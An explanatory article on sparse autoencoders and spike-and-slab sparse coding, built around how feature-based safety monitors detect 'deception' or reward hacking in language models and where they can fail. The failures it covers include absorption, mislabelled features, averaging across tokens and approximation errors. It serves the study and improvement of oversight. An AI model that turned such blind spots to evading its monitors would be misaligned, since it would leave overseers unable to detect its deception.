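# Uncertainty over which dictionary features are active, and what it means for safety monitors

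## Dictionary features and the monitors that read them

Sparse coding describes a complicated signal as the sum of a few items picked from a long list. In recent years researchers have applied it to large language models, where the signal is the model's internal state and the items should correspond to concepts such as French text, a bug in a program or a lie. Some safety monitors track an item from such a list, such as "deception", and raise an alarm when it switches on. The standard tools report each item as off, or as on with some strength. Probabilistic sparse coding would add the probability that the item is on. How useful that probability could be to a monitor depends on where the list comes from and how the monitor uses the list.

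### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, often thousands long, called the activation vector. This vector depends only on the token and the text before it, and later layers use these vectors to predict what comes next.

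An activation vector is hard to read one number at a time because most of the numbers do not stand for a single concept. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron (one position in the vector) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* using very small networks. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. A list of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. With nearly right angles, when one concept is present, the vector also points slightly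 along the directions of absent concepts. This interference is tolerable as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through two cases small enough to check by hand. In one, two features share a single number: feature A adds 1 to it and feature B subtracts 1. A reading of 1 means A is active, and −1 means B is. A reading of 0 usually means neither is active, but it also occurs when both are and they cancel. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, they coincide on one token in 10,000, so treating every 0 as "neither" will rarely be wrong.

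The other case puts three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart and their strengths never negative. If only one feature is active, an observer can recover it exactly. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish the result from a vector with no active features. An observer therefore can't directly measure which features are active and has to infer them from their sum, and some sums can be produced by more than one combination of features.

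### How a sparse autoencoder works

A dictionary is the full set of feature directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns one. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and estimates a strength for every feature. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

- scores: z = E(x − b) + a
- strengths: f = σ(z)
- rebuilt vector: x̂ = Df + b

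Each column of the matrix D is one feature direction, and each row of E is the pattern the encoder uses to score one feature. The vector b is a centre point for the activations, the term a shifts the scores up or down, and σ is the activation rule, which turns scores into strengths and sets most of them to exactly zero. Dictionaries have many more features than the activation vectors have entries. The largest dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) has 16 million features and was trained on activation vectors from GPT-4.

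Nobody tells the SAE what the features should be. Training runs through a great many activation vectors and adjusts E, D, a and b to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The right-hand term penalizes feature strength, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The features that are above zero for a given token form its support. The average size of the support over many tokens is L0, the standard measure of how sparse an SAE is.

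Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an encoder of this kind does two jobs at once. It detects which features are active, according to whether each output is zero or positive, and it estimates how strong the active ones are. The penalty on strength helps with detection but biases the estimates, because training can always lower the penalty by shrinking every strength a little. Their design gives each job its own path through the encoder, but the detection path still classifies each feature as either active or inactive.

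### Three rules for switching a feature on

SAEs differ mainly in their activation function σ. ReLU, the oldest of the common choices, keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of active features in advance and doesn't need a penalty on their strength. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ for each feature, keeps scores above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

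The choice of rule can change the answer for the same activation vector. Here are six invented scores, with k set to 3 and every θ set to 1:

| Feature | Score | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Persuasion | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Deception | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Money | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Poetry | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French text | −1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

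"Deception" is on under ReLU and TopK and off under JumpReLU. Under TopK its status also depends on its rivals: if the score for "money" rose from 0.2 to 1.0, "deception" would drop to zero with its own score unchanged. (In practice the encoder, the dictionary and the rule train together, so the scores would differ from one SAE to another as well.)

All three rules are shortcuts for a slower calculation. Classical sparse coding estimates the feature strengths for each activation vector separately, improving the estimate over many rounds. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that one round of a standard method, starting from all zeros, has the form of an SAE encoder, and that different penalties on active features produce ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. An SAE stops after that one round and relies on training to make the estimate accurate. The remaining loss of accuracy is called the amortisation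 gap.

### A monitor in three steps

A monitor built on dictionary features is a rule with three steps:

1. Run the encoder on each token and read the strengths of the chosen features.
2. Combine those strengths, across features and across tokens, into one score.
3. Raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest monitor uses one feature's highest strength anywhere in the response. More elaborate monitors use a small trained classifier to combine the strengths of several features. The monitor in Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, is meant to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training objective to score well without doing what the designers wanted. At each monitored layer, a classifier converts the SAE strengths for a token into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor averages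 these numbers over the tokens of the reasoning or the answer, then over layers, and raises an alarm if the result is 0.5 or more.

Step two, combining a feature's strengths across tokens, affects which answers a monitor flags. If "deception" has strength 5 on one token of a 200-token answer and zero on the rest, the maximum is 5 and the average is 0.025. A monitor that averages could easily miss this answer. A monitor that takes the maximum will catch it, but has more chances to raise a false alarm on longer answers.

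Some monitors run while the model is still answering. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes one that labels each token as the model produces it, using only that token and the ones before it. This monitor tracks business topics, not dangers, but the same design suits a safety monitor that has to interrupt a response partway through.

Monitoring doesn't strictly require a dictionary. Someone who knows in advance which concept to watch for, and has labelled examples of it, can train a classifier, called a dense probe, directly on the activation vector. As Shi and colleagues note, a dictionary's particular appeal is that it supplies candidate concepts nobody had thought to specify.

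### What can be uncertain

When a monitor reports that "deception" is on, there are three separate things to doubt.

One of the three doubts is about the support, the set of features that are active for a given token. Even if we take the dictionary as given, interference makes it hard to tell whether a particular feature is active, as in the example of the two features that cancel. A probability from sparse coding addresses only this doubt.

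Another source of uncertainty is the dictionary itself, since a feature's direction may match only part of a concept the model uses, or none at all. Training rewards reconstructing the model's activations accurately with few features, which is a different goal from finding the concepts a monitor needs. *GAVEL* (2026), a paper on rule-based monitoring, points out that an SAE is not guaranteed to find the specific concepts a safety policy names. Two SAEs that start from different random values can also learn different directions for the same information.

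A dictionary can fail even when it rebuilds every vector perfectly. Suppose a model has one direction for deception and another, at right angles to it, for a narrower concept that only ever occurs with it, such as deception about money. The natural dictionary contains both directions and uses two features for a token about a financial lie. If the sum of the two directions replaces the narrower one, the same token needs only one feature, the rebuilt vector is just as accurate, and the penalty on feature strength is lower. The "deception" feature then stays at zero on exactly the tokens where the lie is about money. This effect is called absorption, and Shi and colleagues set out its arithmetic. Computing exactly which features are active would not help, because the deception feature really is off relative to that dictionary.

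The last doubt is whether a feature's label is right. Training gives features numbers but no names, so people or other language models look at texts on which a feature is strong and write a short description. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" fits all of those cases but is far too broad. Similarly, a feature labeled "deception" might respond to any story with a liar in it. A 95% probability that this feature is active means a 95% probability that deception is present only if the label is correct.

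Uncertainty over which features are active is separate from the model's own uncertainty about the world. A model may give a 60% chance that a certain battle took place in 1643, and that figure shows up in the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The activation vector at that moment may still leave no doubt about which features are active. A model can also answer with complete confidence when its activation vector leaves the set of active features ambiguous.

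### Calibration

A source of probabilities is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. In an example from *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), a classifier gives each of ten cases a probability of 0.7 and is right on seven, so it is perfectly calibrated on those ten cases. No single case could show this, because a feature, for example, is either active or inactive, and neither outcome matches a probability of 0.7.

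Stated probabilities vary from case to case, so the usual check sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the average stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Calibrated probabilities fall on the diagonal. Points below it mean the stated probabilities are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, weights the gap by the share of cases in that bin, and adds up the results:

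ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, does not use bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower values are better for both the Brier score and the binned measure.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards a method for distinguishing tokens where a feature is active from tokens where it isn't. If a feature is active on seven of ten tokens, a method that assigns every token a probability of 0.7 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. Assigning 0.9 to every token gives an ECE of 0.2 and a Brier score of 0.25. Assigning 1 to the seven active tokens and 0 to the other three gives 0 on both measures. The constant 0.7 therefore has the same ECE as the perfect answer, although it is useless for telling one token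 from another.

Both measures can hide large relative errors on rare events, and most dictionary features are off for most tokens. Lane gives the example of a stated probability of 0.001 for something that happens 1% of the time. The probability is wrong by a factor of ten, but the ECE is only 0.009. The Brier score for such an event is also nearly the same whether the stated probability is always zero (0.01) or always the correct 1% (0.0099). For a rare feature, it therefore helps to examine the higher probabilities separately or to use bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal widths. ECE also tends to be higher on small samples, even when the underlying calibration is the same.

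A more basic difficulty is that checking calibration requires knowing what actually happened. People can read and label the responses to check a monitor's final alarm, but there are no known correct answers for checking a single feature inside a real language model.

### Detection measures

The standard measures of a detector compare its alarms with the truth. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, and a monitor flags 28, including 8 of the deceptive ones.

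- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 8 of 28, or 29%.
- Recall is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that set off an alarm: 20 of 990, or 2%.

Most alarms are false, even at a 2% false-positive rate, because harmless responses are much more common here than deceptive ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more deception but also set off more false alarms.

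AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two deceptive responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the deceptive response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve detection, because if the scores stay in the same order, the monitor can catch the same responses at the same false-positive rate as before.

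### What a zero leaves out

In the table of invented scores, JumpReLU sets both "deception" (0.9) and "French text" (−1.7) to zero, even though "deception" only just missed its threshold and "French text" was far below its own. A monitor that reads strengths therefore can't tell from the zeros which feature was close to its threshold.

A monitor that read the raw scores would recover some of the missing information, but a raw score is not a probability. A score of 0.9 may come from a faint trace of deception or from overlap with a strongly active neighbouring feature, and the monitor cannot tell which from the score alone.

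For the two features that share a single number, we can calculate exactly how much information is lost. Suppose each is on for 10% of tokens, independently. If the shared number is 1, feature A is on and feature B is certainly off. If it is 0, either both are off (81% of all tokens) or both are on (1%), so the chance that B is on is about 1.2%. A ReLU reader outputs exactly zero for B whether the shared number is 1 or 0. This hidden chance is larger if the features tend to occur together. It is 5.6% when both are on for 5% of tokens and neither is on for 85%.

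A 1.2% chance that a feature is active on one token doesn't justify an alarm. But step two of a monitor may combine hundreds of tokens, and the total is zero whether the feature had a small chance of being active on each token or no chance at all. Responses with equal totals tie in the ranking, so AUROC treats their order as random. An inclusion probability, the probability that a feature is active given the activation vector, would distinguish 0% from 1.2%.

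## Spike-and-slab sparse coding and the probability that a feature is active

An inclusion probability depends on how often each feature is active, how strong it tends to be, and how much of the activation vector is noise. An SAE does not represent these quantities. Spike-and-slab sparse coding is a model that specifies all three. Researchers developed it for images and sound, but the same mathematics applies to activation vectors.

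### The model

Statisticians introduced the spike-and-slab prior in 1988 to decide which variables belong in a regression. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, used it to learn features for recognising objects in images, and called their version S3C. The model describes how a vector x comes about:

1. Each feature i has a switch hᵢ, the spike variable, which is 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise.
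2. Each feature also has a value sᵢ, the slab variable, which follows a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ.
3. The strength of the feature is fᵢ = hᵢsᵢ, so it is exactly zero whenever the switch is off.
4. The vector is x = Df + noise. The noise in each entry is normal, with mean zero and variance σ².

D is the dictionary, as before, and each of its directions has length 1. (For an SAE's dictionary, we would first subtract the centre point b from x.)

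Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012), in *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, compare the model to a piano. The switch represents whether a key is pressed at a given moment, and the slab represents how loudly a pressed key sounds.

Separate parameters for the probability that a feature is active (πᵢ) and its average strength when active (μᵢ) are useful for safety features. A "deception" feature might be active on only one token in a thousand but strong when it is, which the model can represent with a small πᵢ and a large μᵢ.

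### Why a Laplace prior gives no probability of zero

Ordinary sparse coding also has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose the noise is normal and each strength follows a Laplace distribution, whose density peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The most probable strengths for a vector are then those that minimise the squared error plus λ times the total strength, the same quantity that SAE training uses.

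That single best answer contains exact zeros because the density has a sharp corner at its peak. But as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, each strength under this prior is zero with probability zero. Under the Laplace model, the probability that "deception" is exactly off is therefore 0 for every token, whatever the vector. We could instead compute the probability that the strength is below 0.1, but the result would depend on the cutoff, and the model doesn't specify one.

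Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2011), in *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, describe this as the difference between weak and strong sparsity. Averaging over the plausible strengths under a Laplace prior gives many values near zero (weak sparsity), while only a prior with a spike gives values of exactly zero (strong sparsity). In their tests on several data sets, spike-and-slab models predicted unseen data better than models with the ordinary penalty.

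Another drawback of the Laplace prior is that λ affects both how often a feature is active and how strong it is when active. Take one feature whose direction has a dot product of 0.9 with the vector. With λ at 0.4, the best answer sets features with dot products below 0.2 to zero and gives this one a strength of 0.7. Raising λ to 1 raises the cutoff to 0.5, so the feature is active less often, but it also shrinks the strength to 0.4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their gated SAE to avoid this shrinkage. In S3C, πᵢ controls how often a feature is active without changing its strength.

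### From supports to inclusion probabilities

We can now derive the inclusion probability. Write S for one possible support.

Before we see the vector, the probability of S, written p(S), is a product over all N features, with πᵢ for each feature in S and 1 − πᵢ for each feature outside it.

If S is the true support, x is a sum of fixed directions with normally distributed strengths, plus normal noise. Such a sum is itself normal:

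p(x | S) = Normal(x; mean D_S μ_S, covariance σ²I + D_S V_S D_Sᵀ)

Here D_S contains only the directions in S, μ_S their mean strengths, and V_S the variances of those strengths, while I is the identity matrix. The formula measures how well S fits the vector, averaged over every strength its features could have. Sheikh and colleagues use this closed form, so they don't need to approximate the strengths.

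Bayes' rule combines the two parts:

P(S | x) = p(S) p(x | S) / Σ p(S′) p(x | S′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible support S′. The inclusion probability of feature i is then the total for the supports that contain it:

P(hᵢ = 1 | x) = Σ P(S | x), over all S that contain i

Each feature can be active or inactive, so N features have 2^N possible supports, or sets of active features. Ten features have 1,024, which a computer can enumerate instantly. For the 16 million features in the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, the number of supports has almost five million digits. Ruling out large supports doesn't help enough, because there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to pick 20 active features from 10,000.

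The sum would be easy if all the directions were at right angles. Each feature's probability would then depend only on its own dot product with the vector, and we could calculate the probabilities one by one. In superposition the directions overlap, so the probabilities depend on one another.

If the activation vectors came from this model with the right settings, exact inclusion probabilities would be calibrated automatically. In practice, the calculation has to be approximate and the model is at best roughly right, and either problem can make the probabilities miscalibrated.

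### An example with two features

Suppose the dictionary has two directions in a plane, (1, 0) for "deception" and (0.8, 0.6) for "fiction". An active feature always has strength 1, which keeps the arithmetic short. The noise variance is 0.1 in each dimension, and the observed vector is (0.9, 0.3).

The dot product of the vector with "deception" is 0.9. With "fiction" it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6, which is also 0.9. A simple encoder that switches on every feature whose dot product exceeds 0.5 switches on both.

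The exact calculation covers only four supports. With a fixed strength, the likelihood of each support is proportional to exp(−squared error / 0.2), where 0.2 is twice the noise variance. The last two columns give the posterior probability of each support under two priors.

| Active features | Predicted vector | Squared error | Fit | Priors: deception 0.01, fiction 0.1 | Priors: both 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
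| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.131 | 0.076 |
| Deception only | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.072 | 0.461 |
| Fiction only | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.796 | 0.461 |
| Both | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

For instance, the weight of "fiction only" under the unequal priors is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.607 = 0.060. The four weights add up to 0.0754, so the posterior probability of "fiction only" is 0.80.

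Adding the probabilities of the rows that contain a feature gives that feature's inclusion probability. With the unequal priors, this is 0.07 for "deception" and 0.80 for "fiction", while with equal priors it is 0.46 for both. Only the base rates differ between the two cases, since the vector, the dictionary and the simple encoder's output are the same.

Either feature can account for the vector alone, so once one of them does, little is left for the other to explain. This effect is called explaining away. With the unequal priors, if we knew that "fiction" was off, the vector would multiply the odds of "deception" by about 55 (0.607 divided by 0.011), making its probability 0.36. If we knew that "fiction" was on, the vector would divide those odds by 55, making the probability 0.0002. The inclusion probability averages the two cases, weighted by how likely each is, which gives 0.20 × 0.36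 + 0.80 × 0.0002 = 0.07.

A method that scores each feature without considering the other would give 0.36 for "deception", which is about five times too high. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast S3C with restricted Boltzmann machines, an older family of models in which features with similar directions all switch on together. In S3C, such features compete, and only the most relevant tend to remain active.

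With equal priors, the posterior has two separate peaks, "deception only" and "fiction only", and puts almost no probability on "both". The two inclusion probabilities don't show this. Multiplying them gives 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21 for the chance that both features are on, but the correct figure is about 0.001. A monitor whose alarm depends on a combination of features therefore needs the probability of the combination itself. A single best answer also hides the second peak, because it includes one feature and drops the other even though the evidence for them is equal. Sheikh and colleagues note that the number of peaks can grow exponentially with the number of features, whereas a Laplace prior always leads to a single peak.

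The assumption that every active feature has strength 1 matters here because the observed vector is exactly half of one direction plus half of the other. Ordinary sparse coding allows any strength, and with λ at 0.2 its best solution has both features on at 0.44. In a spike-and-slab model, widening the slab so that strengths vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the probability that both are on from 0.001 to 0.02 with equal priors. With the unequal priors, the probability of "deception" stays at 0.07 and that of "fiction" falls from 0.80 to 0.72. So in this example the inclusion probability of "deception" depends heavily on its base rate and hardly at all on the width of the slab.

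### Factorised approximation

For a real dictionary, some approximation has to replace the sum over supports. (An SAE's encoder is one such approximation, learned in advance for all tokens.) S3C uses variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. Its family, with members Q, treats the features as independent once the vector is known:

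Q(h, s) = Q(h₁, s₁) × Q(h₂, s₂) × … × Q(h_N, s_N)

Each factor preserves the dependence between a feature's switch and its strength, but Q treats different features as independent. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) under Q, where P is the true posterior. The divergence becomes large when Q puts weight on a support that has almost no probability under P.

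The algorithm starts every feature at its prior probability. It then repeatedly recalculates each probability from the current values of the others, typically for about 20 rounds. In the two-feature example, with strengths fixed at 1 and the unequal priors, the recalculation comes down to two lines:

- q(deception) = sigmoid(−4.6 + 4 − 8 × q(fiction))
- q(fiction) = sigmoid(−2.2 + 4 − 8 × q(deception))

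The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns log-odds into a probability. The numbers −4.6 and −2.2 are the log-odds of the two priors. The 4 is the evidence from the vector when the other feature is off. The 8 is the overlap between the directions, 0.8, divided by the noise variance.

These lines converge to 0.0006 for "deception" and 0.86 for "fiction". The exact values are 0.07 and 0.80, so the approximation underestimates the probability of "deception" by a factor of more than 100. This happens because the algorithm subtracts 86% of the fiction direction from the vector and then estimates "deception" from the remainder. It never evaluates the case where "fiction" is absent, which has probability 0.20 and accounts for nearly all the probability of "deception".

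With equal priors, the result depends on the order of the updates. If the algorithm updates one feature at a time, the feature updated first ends with an inclusion probability near 0.85 and the other near 0.007, although the evidence for the two is identical. This result has a divergence of 0.61. The product of the correct inclusion probabilities has a higher divergence, 1.24, because it assigns a probability of 0.21 to both features being active. Minimizing the divergence therefore favors a confident wrong answer over the correct marginals.

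S3C itself updates all features at once so that the computation can run in parallel on graphics processors, and it moves each feature only part of the way to its new value to keep the updates stable. Two features that start with equal probabilities therefore stay equal, and in this example both settle at 0.32. That is closer to 0.46, but it implies a 10% chance that both features are active.

In exchange, the method scales well. Goodfellow and colleagues trained more than 8,000 features on colour images with over 3,000 numbers each. The resulting probabilities were sparse, with 99.7% of them below 0.01 in a sample from a model trained on small image patches. An earlier workshop paper by Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery*, used these approximate inclusion probabilities as inputs to a linear classifier, much as a monitor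 might. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 78.8% for ordinary sparse coding, each with a margin of 0.9 points. S3C's advantage appeared with a medium amount of labelled data. These results are weak evidence about calibration, though, because a classifier learns its own weight for each input and can work well even if the probabilities are consistently too low.

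### Truncated approximation

Sheikh and colleagues keep the exact formula but apply it to only a small selection of supports. For each vector, their method works as follows:

1. Score every feature by how well it would explain the vector if it were the only active feature.
2. Keep the features with the highest scores as a shortlist.
3. List every support made up of at most γ features from the shortlist, and add every support with a single feature.
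4. Calculate the exact weight of each listed support, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

The step fits into expectation maximisation (EM), a training procedure that alternates between calculating posterior probabilities and adjusting the model's settings to match them. For example, the new value of πᵢ is the average inclusion probability of feature i over the training data. EM can therefore use the data to estimate the base rates that mattered in the two-feature example.

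In one of the paper's image experiments, with 256 features, a shortlist of 18 features and γ = 3, truncation reduced the number of supports to evaluate from roughly 10⁷⁷ to about 1,200.

The method also preserves explaining away and separate peaks, because it compares whole supports. If we drop "both" from the four supports in the two-feature example, the inclusion probability of "deception" changes from 0.0725 to 0.0724 with unequal priors, and from 0.4624 to 0.4619 with equal ones.

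To check the shortlist, Sheikh and colleagues generated data from models with 10 or 12 features, small enough to compute the exact sum. About two features were active in each example, and each shortlist contained four or five features. The selected supports held more than 99% of the posterior probability on average.

They also compared their truncated method with a factorised one that Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla published in 2011, testing how well each recovered the original directions from mixed signals such as speech. The factorised method has a known bias towards directions at right angles, because its independence assumption holds for those directions. On a benchmark of 20 speech sources with added noise, its accuracy fell as the true directions moved away from right angles, while the truncated method's accuracy improved. But the two methods tied on a set of brain recordings, and the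 factorised method did better on some benchmarks with only 200 data points. Still, superposition forces a language model's directions to overlap, so the factorised method's bias could distort the dictionary as well as the probabilities.

Truncation introduces its own bias because it gives every support left off the list a probability of exactly zero. If "deception" misses the shortlist, the only listed support that contains it is "deception" alone, which explains almost nothing on a token with dozens of active features. Its estimated inclusion probability will be close to zero whatever the exact probability is. Faint features are more likely to miss the shortlist because the scoring step measures how well each feature explains the whole vector on its own. However, the score leaves out base rates, so it doesn't penalise a feature for being rare.

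The number of active features is another obstacle. A shortlist of ten features has at most 1,024 combinations, but a shortlist of 30 can have about a billion. The tests above had only a few active features per example, whereas SAEs for language models often have dozens per token.

### Sampling

A sampler moves at random from one support to another instead of listing them. Over a long run, it visits each support in proportion to its posterior probability. The inclusion probability of "deception" is then the share of the run in which "deception" was on.

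For each feature in turn, the sampler in Mohamed and colleagues computes the probability that the switch is on, given the current state of all the other features, and turns the switch on with that probability. If the switch is on, it then draws a strength. Averaging over the possible strengths before setting the switch made the sampler explore faster than simpler schemes.

This procedure has no bias given unlimited time, but in a short run it can get stuck at one peak. To get from "deception only" to "fiction only" by changing one switch at a time, the sampler must pass through "neither" or "both". In the two-feature example with equal priors, "neither" has a probability of 0.076, and the sampler crosses often enough. If the noise variance were 0.02 instead of 0.1, "deception" would switch off only about once in 54 million passes. A run of 10,000 passes that started at "deception only" would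 almost certainly give "deception" a probability of 1, when the exact answer is 0.5.

Sampling is also imprecise for rare features. Even without any sticking, estimating a probability of 0.07 from 1,000 independent samples leaves a standard error of 0.008. If the true probability is 0.0001, most runs of that length would contain no samples with the feature active, and the estimate would be zero. A monitor would also have to draw these samples for every token.

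Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions*, call sampling from this posterior the theoretical gold standard for uncertainty about which variables matter, and ask when a fast algorithm can provably do it. Earlier guarantees covered cases where the noise is so low or so high that the relevant variables are either obvious or hopeless to identify, or where the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to the number of candidate variables. Neither case fits a large dictionary with a few uncertain features.

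Their own algorithm first uses a standard sparse estimate to identify the features that stand out clearly from the noise. It removes the contribution of those features and provisionally treats the remaining ones as if their directions did not overlap. It then corrects for the overlap by randomly rejecting some of the proposed sets of active features. At any noise level, its samples are provably close to the exact posterior if the vector has at least k³ entries, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the dictionary, where k is the average number of active features.

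That condition is hard for language models to meet. With 34 active features, k³ is 39,304, but the activation vectors of a small model such as GPT-2 have 768 entries. Even ignoring the extra factor, 768 entries are enough for only nine active features. The proof also assumes that the directions come from certain random families, in which the directions in any small group are nearly at right angles to each other. A trained dictionary contains related concepts with similar directions, and the support is most uncertain in those cases. The algorithm might still work when these conditions aren't met, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

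### Dependence between features

All three methods approximate the posterior of a model whose prior treats the features as independent. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption probably makes S3C a poor description of how real data arise. They didn't consider that a problem because they wanted useful features for a classifier, but it is a problem when the probabilities themselves are the output.

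Some concepts can't be independent, because one implies another. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data for testing SAEs, gives the example of "golden retriever", which implies "dog", which implies "animal". An independent prior gives some probability to "golden retriever" being active when "dog" is not. The benchmark includes such hierarchies and features that tend to occur together, on the grounds that features in real networks are rarely independent.

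Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, measured dependence in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They recorded only whether each feature was on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ cᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The numbers cᵢ account for how often each feature is active. After allowing for all the other features, features i and j tend to be active together if Jᵢⱼ is positive and tend to exclude each other if it is negative. If every Jᵢⱼ were zero, the features would be independent, as the spike-and-slab prior assumes.

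The couplings revealed groups of related features for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. According to the paper, many concepts vary continuously, and an SAE covers each one with several features, each responding to part of the range. Features that jointly describe the same part of the range then occur together, while features for distant parts rarely do.

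These couplings describe the output of SAEs, which is not quite the same as the concepts in the model. A limit on the number of active features makes them compete, which could create some exclusion by itself. But it wouldn't explain why the groups correspond to recognisable subjects.

An Ising model could in principle replace the independent prior. In the two-feature example, if each feature keeps its base rate of 0.1 but both are on for 5% of tokens, the probability that both are on given the vector rises from 0.0009 to 0.008, and each inclusion probability falls from 0.46 to 0.44. The prior would matter more for a vector that fitted several supports about equally well, but this vector is strong evidence against both features being on. The difficulty is again computational. Spike-and-slab models with links between features had appeared by 2008, but Goodfellow and colleagues knew of none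 applied to image patches larger than 16 by 16 pixels.

### Dependence between tokens

S3C also gives each token's vector the same prior, regardless of which features were active on earlier tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues showed in *Priors in Time* (2025; ICLR 2026) that SAEs make the same assumption. The SAE penalty is a sum over tokens, and a penalty corresponds to the negative logarithm of a prior, so the sum corresponds to a product of identical priors, one for each token. Under that product, tokens are independent and the expected number of active features is the same everywhere in a text.

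Activation vectors in language models fit neither part of that description. In two models, Lubana and colleagues found that the vectors for up to 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Their estimate of how many dimensions the vectors effectively occupy at each position rose steadily through a text, but stayed nearly flat in artificial data that they constructed to have the same statistics at every position. A fixed limit on the number of active features could therefore be too low late in a long text.

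The 80% figure is for whole activation vectors, not switches, so it doesn't measure how strongly one token's support predicts the next token's. But the effect on an inclusion probability could be large. Suppose "deception" was clearly active on the last few tokens, and this raises its prior on the current token from 0.01 to 0.5. With the prior for "fiction" still at 0.1, the vector (0.9, 0.3) gives "deception" an inclusion probability of 0.89 instead of 0.07. If the recent text contains no sign of deception, the correct probability could be well below 0.07. So the independent model's probabilities might be right on average over all tokens but wrong in each kind of context.

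Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each vector into a part predictable from context and a new part, and applying the independent sparse code only to the new part. Their method identified boundaries between events in stories, which ordinary SAEs had trouble doing.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) tests a change of prior more directly, using image models, which divide a picture into patches as language models divide text into tokens. Shuffling the patches doesn't change an ordinary SAE's training objective, so the objective doesn't favour a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, a patch's true neighbours accounted for more of its activation vector than an equal number of random patches from the same picture did.

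Their Spatial-SAE adds a prior under which one part of the code varies smoothly between neighbouring patches and another part captures local detail. On artificial data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. On real photographs, they compared the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of the best single feature for each kind of object with that of a dense probe. For TopK SAEs, the prior raised the feature's score from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's.

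The gain came with a loss of accuracy in the rebuilt vectors, mostly in fine detail. The results support a prior that links neighbouring patches, but they don't show whether such a prior would produce calibrated probabilities, because Spatial-SAE, like an ordinary SAE, returns a single estimate of each feature's strength.

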